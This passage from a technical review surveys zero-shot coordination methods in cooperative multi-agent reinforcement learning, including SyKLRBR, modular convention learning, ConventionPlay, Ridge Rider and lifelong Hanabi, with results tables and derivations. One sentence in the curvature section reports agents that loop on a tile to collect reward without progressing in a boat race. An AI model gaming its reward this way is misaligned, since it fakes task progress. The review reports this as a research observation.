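Cui and colleagues repeated each form of training with five seeds. Pairing each level with the level below shows how much the higher level depends on the specific partner it trained with.

| Level | Sequential, own partner | Sequential, partner from another run | Synchronous, own partner | Synchronous, partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
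| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

After sequential training, a level 5 agent scored almost 6 points less when paired with a level 4 agent from another run, compared with 0.3 points less after synchronous training. Under both schemes, level 5 agents and their own level 4 partners lost all their lives in only 0.4% of games. With level 4 partners from other runs, the rate was 19.8% after sequential training and 0.6% after synchronous training. The 19.8% rate has a margin of ±18.0 percentage points, so some pairings must have failed far more often than others.

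The fatal moves came from badly wrong predictions. In more than 90% of the cases, the network predicted a gain from playing the card and a loss from hinting or discarding, although both were safe. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the unfamiliar partner had led the agent into positions unlike any in its training.

The main table lists each method and what it must be given. Color Bot, Rank Bot and Clone Bot are the same kinds of test partner as in the Off-Belief Learning experiments. Each of the three hierarchies has five levels.

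| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 | Known symmetries |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 | Simulator access |
| Sequential k-level | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 | None listed |
| Synchronous k-level | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 | None listed |
| SyKLRBR | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 | None listed |

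Synchronous training raised the cross-play score by about 5 points, to 22.14, and the extra best response added another 1.15. The sequentially trained agents already scored about 11 points higher than the k-level agents of 2020, which reached 6.14 in cross-play at level 5. Cui and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to modern engineering, which let them run 6,400 games at once for each learner.

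The fifth level of a synchronously trained cognitive hierarchy scored 21.42 in cross-play and 14.59 with Clone Bot, both slightly below synchronous k-level reasoning. About three quarters of its training partners came from levels 1 and 2. Such weak partners make hints less reliable and give an agent less reason to give hints.

Whether SyKLRBR set a new record with Clone Bot depends on which paper's score for Off-Belief Learning is used. Cui and colleagues report 16.00 for the level 4 Off-Belief Learning agent, which puts SyKLRBR ahead by 0.59. Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for what appears to be the same agent, which puts SyKLRBR behind by 0.17. The papers also give different numbers of human games used to train Clone Bot, 208,974 and 240,954, but a difference in the bot probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because both papers report identical scores for Other-Play and sequential k-level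 reasoning. The safest reading is that the two methods were about equal with this partner. Off-Belief Learning was clearly better with Color Bot, and SyKLRBR with Rank Bot.

### What the method needs

Cui and colleagues mention two requirements beyond the kinds listed in the table's last column: lifelong learning needs a pool of trained agents, and Ridge Rider, which searches along the curvature of the loss, takes an extremely large amount of computation. Their own method needs neither symmetries nor a resettable simulator, and it creates its partners during training.

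Synchronous training needs several learners running at once. Each level had a machine with 30 CPU cores and two GPUs. If the extra best response also has its own machine, one run uses 180 cores and 12 GPUs for a day, or 288 GPU-hours. By comparison, each of the high-entropy agents that now hold the cross-play record took more than 40 hours to train on one newer GPU.

Designers must also agree on more than the table shows. Hu and colleagues point out that the exact choice of level 0 in a cognitive hierarchy can change the final policy. The number of levels and the mixture of partners matter too. The result may also depend on how fast each level learns, because the benefit comes from the versions that a partner passes through during training. The theory of k-level reasoning does not cover this effect of learning speed.

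Parallel training doesn't solve the lever game either, because level 1 still learns with a random partner and no higher level would increase its reward by switching to the 0.9 lever.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can still be brittle with unfamiliar bots. SyKLRBR scored between 16.59 and 17.62 with the three test partners, about 6 points below its cross-play score. One possible cause is that level $k$ learns only from games with level $k-1$ but later partners level $k+1$, whose play may lead to positions that level $k$ has not practised.

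### Tests outside Hanabi

Cui and colleagues tested only two-player Hanabi. Later experiments in other games are small, and they alter the method.

*Training human-AI agent in Overcooked* (Vos, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a six-agent version of SyKLRBR in Overcooked. The agents had no memory, so they could not adapt to a partner during play. In a cramped kitchen where each cook can prepare meals alone, the SyKLRBR agent averaged 107 points with four kinds of unfamiliar partner, slightly below agents from population training (112) and self-play (109). Its scores varied less from partner to partner, and with a human proxy bot it scored highest of the methods, about one point above the next. Vos had not tuned the training settings.

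In a second kitchen, neither cook could serve a meal without the other, and training failed. A pair that included a random agent delivered about one meal in 2,000 games. Level 1 at first learned from small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot, but it got worse as the program phased them out, and the higher levels then declined too. Vos's version made this worse by using the random agent in about 40% of training games, whereas Cui and colleagues used it in less than 1% of the final agent's games. But in both versions, level 1 trains only with the random agent. The method therefore needs a game in which a competent player can achieve something with a random partner. Hanabi allows this because a player can use whatever a random hint reveals.

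*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) used a two-level version of SyKLRBR as a baseline. It replaced the random level 0 with self-play agents that each follow a fixed convention, so the test is weak evidence about grounded play, but it does show a weakness of learning only to respond. In a repeated matching game where some conventions score higher than others, each agent was paired with adaptive partners that knew several conventions, and its score was measured as a percentage of the best possible with that partner. The altered SyKLRBR agent reached 59%, a plain best response to the fixed agents 65%, and ConventionPlay 75%. The baselines often settled for the first convention that worked. ConventionPlay trains its agent with followers that know different sets of conventions, so the agent learns to try the higher-scoring ones before giving way. When every convention had the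 same score, the gap between the two methods was less than 3 points.

Recent methods also try to discover a partner's depth of reasoning during play. An agent of order $k$ predicts its partner's move by assuming that the partner reasons at order $k-1$, and *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that language-model agents coordinate better when they adapt their order to the partner's. For games against opponents of unknown depth, *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) trains a selector that switches among ready-made level-k policies during the game.

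## Separate modules for the rules of a task and the conventions of a partner

Most of the methods so far try to keep private conventions out of an agent's policy. But many partners, especially people, already have conventions and may not give them up. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), Shih, Sawhney and colleagues instead let an agent learn its partners' conventions but store them separately from its knowledge of the task. Similarly, a basketball player who joins a new team already knows how to dribble and shoot, and only has to learn the team's hand signals.

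### How the modules share the work

The framework covers a family of tasks with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards. In state $s$ under rewards $R$, the value of each partner action $a_p$ is the expected return if the learning agent responds optimally to it. $Q_s^R$ is the set of these values, and a partner's convention is a function $\rho$ that picks an action based on them. Shih and colleagues assume that if the values in a state are the same in two tasks, the partner acts the same way in both, so the convention carries over.

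The agent's network has one task module, which it uses with everyone, and one partner module for each partner. The task module $g^t$ reads the state and outputs a probability for each action, along with a list of numbers $z$ that describes the state. The module for partner $i$ reads only $z$ and outputs its own probabilities. The policy is the normalised product of the two outputs:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g_i^p(a\mid z),$$

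where $Z_i$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Nothing in this formula forces the modules to specialise. The task module could give every action the same probability and leave all the work to the partner modules. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

$$D(s)=\sum_a\left|\,g^t(a\mid s)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of training partners. The penalty pulls the task module towards the average best response, which is how the agent should act if it doesn't know who its partner is. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength.

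### The two-context bandit

In the paper's running example, two players see context A or context B and each pull one of four arms. They score 1 if they pull the same good arm. Only arm 1 is good in context A, while arms 2 and 4 are good in context B. Suppose half the training partners always pull arm 2 in context B and the other half always pull arm 4.

In context A, arm 1 is the best response to every partner, so the task module gives it nearly all the probability. In context B, the average best response is an even split between arms 2 and 4, so the partner module only has to break the tie. If it gives arm 2 a probability of 0.9 and arm 4 a probability of 0.1, multiplying these by the even split gives 0.45 and 0.05, which normalise to 0.9 and 0.1. If the task module instead gave all four arms a probability of 1/4 in context B, the penalty would be 1, compared with 0 for the even split.

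For a new partner, the agent starts a new partner module. If that module gives all arms equal weight, the agent still pulls arm 1 in context A. In context B it matches its partner half the time, while choosing at random among all four arms would match a quarter of the time. If the rewards change so that a different arm is good in context A, the task module has to learn the new arm, but the convention for context B still applies.

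### The lemma and its assumptions

Shih and colleagues prove that the average best response is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners, which means that it keeps all the information about that distribution. The lemma requires a deterministic agent, one that answers each partner action with a single definite action $f'(s,a_p)$. The probability that a newly drawn partner calls for action $a_e$ is then

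$$P_{\rho}\!\left[f'\!\left(s,\rho(s,Q_s^R)\right)=a_e\right]=p(a_e),$$

where $p(a_e)$ is the average probability of $a_e$ over the best responses. In context B, an average of 1/2 for arm 2 can only mean that half the partners call for arm 2. If responses could be random, the same average could also come from partners who each call for a coin toss.

The lemma covers one state at a time. To apply it to a whole task, the model also assumes that a partner's behaviour in different states is uncorrelated, so seeing a partner's choice in one state does not help predict its choice in another.

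### Tests with programmed partners

Shih and colleagues tested the modules in three tasks.

| Task | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 4 contexts and 8 arms | 10 from self-play, or 4 hand-designed | 10 or 4 |
| Block placing | 6 from self-play, or 3 hand-designed | 6 or 6 |
| Hanabi with 1 colour and 5 ranks | 4 from self-play | 4 |

In block placing, the players have six turns to copy a pattern of one red and one blue block on a 2×2 grid, with 10 points for each correct block. Only the red player sees the pattern, so it has to use its first move as a signal. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the red player first puts its block horizontally next to the blue block's correct cell, then moves it to its own correct cell two turns later. The learning agent played red, and each hand-designed partner had its own fixed way of interpreting the first move. The Hanabi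 game was tiny, with two cards per hand and a maximum score of 5.

The baselines were a single network trained with all partners, a modular network without the penalty or an explicit average best response, and First-Order MAML, which trains a network to adapt after a few updates. In Shih and colleagues' learning curves, the modular agents with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners. In the bandit and block placing, the strongest penalty, $\lambda=0.5$, also brought the task module closest to the true average. Even without the penalty, the task module came closer than the baselines, so the division into modules accounts for part of the improvement.

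To test old partners on new tasks, the experimenters moved the good arm in bandit contexts that had only one, or required the red block to go on a cell that was empty in the pattern. The agents with the penalty again did better than the modular baseline. However, the experimenters had designed the partners in this test to keep their conventions. A separate study tested whether people do the same.

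### What 23 pairs of people did

Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play a bandit with three contexts. The partners sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choice after every try, but could not communicate otherwise. They had five tries at each context of a first task, then moved straight to a second. The counts below come from the individual choices listed in the paper's appendix.

| Context | Good arms | Pairs that scored on the first try |
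|---|---|---|
| First task, A | 1 | 22 |
| First task, B | 3 and 4 | 9 |
| First task, C | 2 and 4 | 13 |
| Second task, A | 3 | 21 |
| Second task, B | 1 and 2 | 11 |
| Second task, C | 2 and 4 | 22 |

In the second task, 22 pairs matched immediately in context C, where the good arms were the same as in the first task, but only 11 did in context B, where the good arms had changed. People therefore carry conventions over, at least in the easiest case, when an identical problem returns within minutes.

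The same choices are evidence against the assumption that behaviour in different states is uncorrelated. By the fifth try of the first task, all 16 pairs that had settled on arm 3 in context B had also settled on arm 2 in context C. Of the seven pairs that had settled on arm 4 in context B, four also chose arm 4 in context C, two chose arm 2, and one had not yet agreed on an arm. Many pairs were probably following a general rule, such as "take the first good arm". An agent that noticed the rule in one context could have predicted the choice in the other.

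*Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (Shih, Ermon and Sadigh, 2022) presents a method that uses such correlations. It describes each partner by a short list of numbers that stays the same in every state, so a few observed actions also help the agent predict what that partner will do in states it has not yet seen with them. The agents learned from recorded games without access to rewards. A version of the modular policy served as a baseline.

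| Test | Modular policy, before and after adapting | New method, before and after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a particle together | 290, 300 | 297, 303 |
| Overcooked with imitations of human players | 17, 19 | 21, 24 |

In a further test, 50 people played Overcooked twice with each agent. After adapting to the first game, the new method scored 26, while the modular policy stayed below 20.

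### Who has to practise with whom

The 2021 paper uses "zero-shot" to mean playing a new task with a partner the agent has already trained with. A new partner always requires more training, in which the agent updates both the task module and a new partner module. When they first meet, the agent therefore has to guess wherever conventions differ.

The agent must also know which task it faces and who its partner is to select the right modules. The training partners must come from the same distribution as the partners it meets later, or the average best response will be misleading. To learn a new task, an agent that knows $2n$ partners must practice with $n$ of them while their partner modules stay frozen. Only the other $n$ can then play the new task with the agent without first practicing it together.

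Two recent papers sought transfer to both new tasks and new partners without separate modules. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of generated tasks. The agents learned general habits that also worked with new partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, added a pool of partners and trained one network both to choose actions and to predict the game's next state, which depends on the environment and the partner's next move. In a foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, agents trained only across environments scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agents. In two Overcooked kitchens, 73 people scored higher with Zhang and colleagues' agent than with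 any of five others, although it had never trained in those kitchens. Its internal state reflected a partner's general skill more than any specific intention. Zhang and colleagues list separating partner information from environment information as future work.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for working with a known partner on new tasks. A program simulates how the partner would have played with various sets of abilities, then compares the results with what happened to infer a list of what the partner can and cannot do. The method needs no training partners, but it needs a model of each task. The list also doesn't show which of two equally feasible plans the partner will choose.

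### ConventionPlay: finding out which conventions a partner knows

A partner may know several conventions, just as a person may speak two languages and follow whichever one the other person chooses. ConventionPlay trains an agent to find the best convention that its partner can follow. The agent does this during play, without being told who the partner is or updating its network. In the repeated matching game, ConventionPlay's agents did better than an altered version of SyKLRBR.

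In the first version, from April 2026, Sriraman and colleagues define a convention as a set of compatible policies. Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the same convention must satisfy

$$J(\pi,\pi')\ge\min\{J(\pi,\pi),J(\pi',\pi')\}-\epsilon,$$

and two policies from different conventions must satisfy

$$J(\pi,\pi')\le\min\{J(\pi,\pi),J(\pi',\pi')\}-\delta,\qquad\delta>\epsilon.$$

Partners who share a convention thus lose at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and partners who don't share one lose at least $\delta$. Taken strictly, these bounds rule out the bilingual speaker, because a policy that belonged to two conventions would have to score lower when paired with itself than it actually does. The October 2026 version drops these bounds and lets conventions overlap.

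In that version, Sriraman and colleagues train the agent in four steps.

1. Train 30 or 40 self-play agents from different seeds, each of which follows one fixed convention.
2. Pair every agent with every other and group those that do well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
3. Train followers. Each practises with agents from at least two conventions, but never from all of them.
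4. Train the final agent, whose network has a memory, with the fixed agents and the followers together.

The grouping also helps correct an uneven set of training partners. In one matching game, self-play rarely found the conventions that covered only one action. Giving every convention equal weight in training raised an agent's score by up to 40% in tests where all conventions were equally common.

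The main experiments used three games: a 20-round matching game with eight actions, a game in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by one of five methods and only one agent can hold it at a time. The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the best possible result with each partner and are compared with the highest score among seven other agents, including two versions of SyKLRBR.

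| Game | Partners | Best other agent | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed convention | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| Matching | Trained followers | 64.2 | 81.1 |
| Matching | Hand-coded followers | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Landmarks | Fixed convention | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Landmarks | Trained followers | 74.8 | 91.3 |
| Landmarks | Hand-coded followers | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed convention | 60.7 | 62.9 |
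| Task-Relay | Trained followers | 18.2 | 67.4 |
| Task-Relay | Hand-coded followers | 28.5 | 68.1 |

The largest gains came in Task-Relay, where two agents that have learned only to follow can get stuck, each waiting for the other to choose a method. The five-level SyKLRBR agent reached only 4.3% there when paired with trained followers.

ConventionPlay agents avoid this because they also learn to lead. When a partner in the matching game kept to the worst convention, they tried others for three to six rounds, while most other agents adopted it after one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report that this testing lowers average reward with fixed partners by 0–5%. The table shows a loss of more than 9 points in the matching game because it counts every partner equally, whereas average reward gives little weight to partners whose conventions earn little reward.

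All the test partners were programs. In the matching game, the gain almost disappeared with hand-coded followers. The designers set the number of conventions by hand, at no more than eight. The agent can only practise conventions that its training partners use, so it depends on methods for building a diverse set of partners. A language model can instead be given a convention as written text.

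## Ridge Rider: searching for policies along the curvature of the loss

ConventionPlay finds a variety of conventions by training dozens of self-play agents and grouping them afterwards. Ridge Rider instead starts from one policy that has no conventions yet and explores different directions away from it in a fixed order. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a general way to find different kinds of solutions to a training problem, with zero-shot coordination as one application. Designers who explore in the same order can identify a solution by its place in that order, so they need no shared labels for levers or cards. They also don't need the list of symmetries that Other-Play requires.

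### Slope and curvature

A policy's $n$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, make up a point $\theta$ in an $n$-dimensional space. Each point has a loss $L(\theta)$, which in a cooperative game is the expected reward with its sign reversed. Ordinary training moves the point downhill. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the slope, and the Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place:

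$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}.$$

A step in most directions also changes the slope in other directions. An eigenvector $e$ is a direction in which this does not happen:

$$He=\lambda e.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The surface bends upwards if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if it is negative. At a saddle point, the slope is zero but some eigenvalues are negative, as on a mountain pass. A small step of length $\delta$ from there along an eigenvector changes the loss by about $\lambda\delta^2/2$, so the loss falls along every eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue. Parker-Holder and colleagues call these directions ridges.

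Gradient descent tends to follow the same direction down each time. Near a saddle, each step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement along eigenvector $e_i$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$. With $\alpha=0.1$, displacements along eigenvectors with eigenvalues −2 and −1 grow by 20% and 10% per step, so after 50 steps the first has grown almost 80 times as much as the second. Restarting from slightly different points therefore often leads to the same type of solution.

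### How the search works

1. Find a starting point with almost no slope that every symmetry of the problem leaves unchanged. Parker-Holder and colleagues call this the maximally invariant saddle. When the policy is a simple table of probabilities, the program can find it without knowing the symmetries, by looking for a small gradient and high entropy. A policy that favoured one of several equivalent actions would have lower entropy.
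2. Calculate the eigenvectors of the Hessian and rank them, starting with the most negative eigenvalue. Each one is a possible branch, and the program can follow it in either direction.
3. Take a small step along one ridge. The eigenvectors turn slightly as the parameters change, so the program recalculates them and continues along the one that overlaps most with the last, even if its rank has changed.
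4. Stop when the loss no longer falls or the new eigenvector no longer resembles the old one. Rank the ridges at this new point and branch again, until no negative curvature remains.
5. Record the rank of the ridge chosen at each branching point. This list is the solution's fingerprint $\Psi$.

For zero-shot coordination, the designers agree in advance which fingerprints to try. Each designer runs the whole search $K$ times and calculates an average score for every fingerprint:

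$$\mathrm{score}(\Psi)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}J(\pi^1_{i,\Psi},\pi^2_{j,\Psi}),$$

where $\pi_{i,\Psi}$ is the joint policy that run $i$ reaches by path $\Psi$. The designer then uses a policy from the fingerprint with the highest score.

### Why equivalent options share an eigenvalue

Suppose levers A, B and C pay the same. At the starting point, swapping two of them for both players changes neither the policy nor the loss, so it leaves the Hessian as it was. If the matrix $P$ performs the swap, then $H=PHP^{\top}$, and for any eigenvector $e$

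$$H(Pe)=PHP^{\top}Pe=PHe=\lambda Pe.$$

The relabelled eigenvector has the same eigenvalue as the original, so "more A, less B" ties with "more C, less B" in the ranking. Any mixture of tied eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the software returns an arbitrary set of them. The same fingerprint can then lead to lever A in one run and lever C in the next. An eigenvalue that occurs only once belongs to a single line through the parameter space, which every run can find.

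Parker-Holder and colleagues prove a limit on the number of different eigenvalues. If the loss and the starting point stay the same under every reordering of $N$ groups of $m$ parameters, with $N>2$, the Hessian has at most

$$n-m(N-2)$$

distinct eigenvalues. Two players who choose among ten levers, with separate parameters for each player, have $n=20$ parameters. If seven of the levers pay the same, then $N=7$ and $m=2$, since each lever has one parameter per player. The limit is $20-2\times5=10$.

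With only two equivalent options, the formula gives no reduction. The direction that favours one option over the other can have its own eigenvalue, so every run ranks it the same. But swapping the options reverses the direction, and one run may follow it to the first option and another to the second. The fingerprint does not record which way a run went. The program keeps the end with the better self-play score, but here the two scores are equal.

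The two-round lever game with two levers has the same problem. Swapping both players' second-round choices after every first round leaves all scores unchanged, so "repeat" and "switch" lie at opposite ends of one ridge. Ridge Rider, like Other-Play, cannot choose between them.

### The harder lever game

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the lever game, in which seven levers give a reward of 1, two give 0.8 and one gives 0.6. The table shows a player's expected reward when paired with a stranger who has chosen the same type of lever.

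| Type of lever | Score in self-play | Chance of a match with a stranger | Expected score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of seven that pay 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| One of two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| The one that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

At an exact saddle that treats equal levers alike, each player's choices give the other the same expected reward from all ten levers. Both players must therefore pull higher-reward levers less often, choosing each lever with a reward of 1 about 9% of the time, each with a reward of 0.8 about 11% and the one with a reward of 0.6 about 15%. There, the direction with the most negative eigenvalue makes both players more likely to pull the 0.6 lever. The first ridge therefore leads to the lever that self-play agents never choose.

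Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this over 25 runs and repeated the experiment five times to estimate the error. As predicted, the first ridge led to the 0.6 lever and scored 0.6 in cross-play. Two other ridges led to levers worth 0.8 and seven to levers worth 1, and all of them scored lower in cross-play. The rule therefore selects the 0.6 lever, the best choice with an independently trained partner. High-entropy training, Off-Belief Learning and k-level reasoning all fail even in the original lever game.

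A designer who made only two runs could easily choose the wrong fingerprint. Half the time, both runs would end at the same 0.8 lever, and the fingerprint that led there would score 0.8 and beat the safe one. With 25 runs, such a coincidence is very unlikely.

Another experiment tested whether Ridge Rider finds more kinds of solutions than ordinary gradient descent. An agent moved through randomly generated decision trees in which some endpoints gave a reward of 10 and the others −1. Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of the good endpoints, whereas gradient descent with the same number of steps found at most half.

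### What the search costs

The exact version recalculates the whole Hessian after every step, which is easy with 20 parameters. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) used a Hanabi policy network with 5.9 million parameters for ordinary self-play. Its Hessian would have about $3.5\times10^{13}$ entries and fill roughly 140 terabytes at four bytes each. The time to find all the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a single step would take on the order of $10^{20}$ operations.

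The approximate version of Ridge Rider never builds this table. It needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$, which standard software can calculate directly:

$$Hv=\nabla\big((\nabla L)\cdot v\big).$$

Multiplying a random vector by $H$ again and again strengthens its component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute terms, so a program can find the extreme eigenvectors from products alone. To follow a ridge after each step, it adjusts the old $e$ and $\lambda$ by gradient descent to reduce the error

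$$\left\|\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{He}{\|e\|}-\frac{e}{\|e\|}\right\|^2,$$

which is zero only if $e$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The program stores a few lists of $n$ numbers instead of $n^2$ entries.

Storage is therefore no longer the main obstacle. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used such products to study language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Each product took about as long as two gradient calculations.

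Parker-Holder and colleagues used the approximate version to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with about 98% accuracy. Updating the eigenvector was essential, and runs that kept the original direction never passed 90% in a search over 2,000 random settings. The test shows that a network can learn by following ridges. But the program followed only one branch, so it did not test whether the full search is computationally feasible.

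Hanabi would add noise because its expected reward is an average over shuffled decks and random moves, so a program has to estimate the Hessian from sampled games. Sampling errors separate eigenvalues that should be equal and can reverse the order of two that are close together. The same fingerprint may then refer to different ridges in different runs, even where no symmetry is involved. Parker-Holder and colleagues did follow ridges in small decision trees using Hessians estimated from 100 samples, and in the smaller trees they found more solutions than a standard learner. They describe these results as only indicative of what would happen in larger problems.

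The ridge that strangers can agree on may also lie in the middle of the ranking. Repeated multiplication finds the eigenvectors at the ends of the spectrum much more easily than those inside it, and an eigenvector with close neighbours is hard to follow. According to a theorem in the paper, the error after $t$ updates of the eigenvector is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{g}{4}\right)^t,$$

where $g$ is the distance to the nearest eigenvalue, or 1/4 if the distance is larger. With a distance of 0.01, halving this bound takes 277 updates, and each update needs new Hessian-vector products. With a distance of zero, the theorem guarantees nothing. Granziol and Juarev's calculations do not remove this difficulty, because they approximate the extreme eigenvalues and give only a statistical picture of the rest.

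Branching multiplies all these requirements. If the search follows six ridges in both directions at every split, five splits produce $12^5=248{,}832$ paths, and 25 runs produce more than 6 million. A designer can skip unpromising branches, but the other designers must skip the same ones, or they may compare different sets of fingerprints.

### Later work on following curvature

Cui and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had scaled Ridge Rider to large reinforcement learning problems. The later curvature-based methods described here have not been shown to scale to large zero-shot coordination problems either, since their papers report no cross-play results in Hanabi or another large cooperative game.

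*Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) introduces Generalized Ridge Rider, a direct successor to Ridge Rider for games in which each player has a separate loss. In such games, the equivalent of the Hessian can have complex eigenvalues, and a saddle may not be the right place to start, so the method instead looks for points where training runs that start close together separate fastest. The paper tests it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, with five parameters per player. The method found both mutual betrayal and cooperation, while 20 random starts of ordinary gradient descent found only betrayal.

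Zero-shot coordination does not need this extension, because a cooperative game has one shared loss. The same paper's method for estimating eigenvectors with less computation is more relevant. Lorraine and colleagues compared it with the original on handwritten digits.

| Hessian-vector products | Accuracy, original method | Accuracy, newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 83% | 89% |
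| 1,000,000 | 91% | 93% |

The newer method is more efficient, but a million products is still a lot for a task that ordinary training solves easily. Lorraine and colleagues chose the task to test how well the program follows eigenvectors, not to produce a strong classifier.

More recent work mostly follows directions with almost no curvature. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes walks that start from a trained network and can often continue indefinitely without changing the loss. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) alternates small steps along flat directions with corrections that restore the network's original outputs. They applied this method to an image classifier with 22 million parameters, almost four times as many as the Hanabi network. The classifier's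 internal representations changed greatly, but its accuracy on a standard image test fell by less than one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to single agents, using a version that preserves estimated reward. In a simulated boat race, the starting agents went round the track as intended. Of ten walks, the three that changed behaviour most ended with agents that stepped on and off one tile to collect reward without making progress.

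These walks show that curvature methods can handle networks larger than a typical Hanabi policy. However, the walks start after training, when a self-play agent already has private conventions. They also do not number the directions they take, so two designers could not use them to pick the same policy.

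## Lifelong learning and other training with pools of partners

Ridge Rider explores many policies to select one. Other methods use many policies as practice partners, so that an agent has experienced several ways of playing before it meets an unfamiliar partner. Researchers have to supply these partners and make sure the pool covers the ways that later partners will play. Even a laboratory with enough computing time to train any number of partners might not produce one that plays like a particular outsider.

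### Lifelong Hanabi

*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) treats new partners as a series of tasks. Lifelong learning is the study of how a program can learn one task after another without losing its earlier skills. The paper's benchmark, Lifelong Hanabi, has three stages.

1. Train a pool of more than 100 agents by self-play.
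2. Take one agent from the pool as the learner and train it with five others in turn, for up to 200 million steps each. The partners' policies stay fixed.
3. Pair the learner with agents from the pool that it has not met, with no further training.

The pool came from ten training methods, with several network designs and seeds for each. The methods combined three basic algorithms (independent Q-learning, SAD and a related method called value decomposition) with Other-Play, with the auxiliary task of predicting one's own cards, or with both. The harder version of the test used partners chosen because they scored badly with the learner at the start.

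Nekoei and colleagues describe their approach as free of handcrafted symmetries. This is true of the learner's own training, but the pool included partners trained with Other-Play, which has to be given the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. These made up two of the five partners in the harder version and five of the ten in a longer sequence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the learner would have done with a pool made without that knowledge.

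### Measuring and reducing forgetting

A network that adapts to a new partner changes the same weights that it used with earlier ones. To measure the damage, let $a_{i,j}$ be the learner's score with partner $j$ after it has trained with partner $i$, scaled so that a perfect 25 counts as 1. Average forgetting after partner $t$ is

$$F_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\left(\max_{l<t}a_{l,j}-a_{t,j}\right).$$

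If the learner once scored 20 points with a partner and now scores 10, its forgetting for that partner is 20/25 − 10/25 = 0.4.

The experiments tested several remedies. Experience replay stores moves from games with earlier partners and mixes them into each update. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most with earlier partners. Averaged gradient episodic memory also stores old games, and removes the part of each update that would make the learner worse at them. The table gives results for the harder version with two standard optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which are rules for turning errors into weight changes.

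| Training | Average score, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Average score, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Averaged gradient episodic memory | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The choice of optimiser mattered about as much as the method used to reduce forgetting. Adam learned each new partner faster but forgot more, while plain SGD, with no method for reducing forgetting, came close to the best score for training with partners one after another. Low forgetting alone does not show that training worked, because an agent that learns nothing from a partner also forgets nothing. Training with all five partners at once scored highest, at 17.5 points out of 25, but it requires every partner to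 be available at the same time.

### Scores with unseen partners

The final test used 20 unseen agents, two from each of the ten methods.

| Agent | Self-play | With 20 unseen partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD with Other-Play | 24.14 | 16.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 23.57 | 18.51 |
| SAD with both | 23.40 | 17.77 |
| Q-learner with replay | 20.91 | 16.32 |
| Q-learner with auxiliary task and replay | 22.34 | 19.17 |
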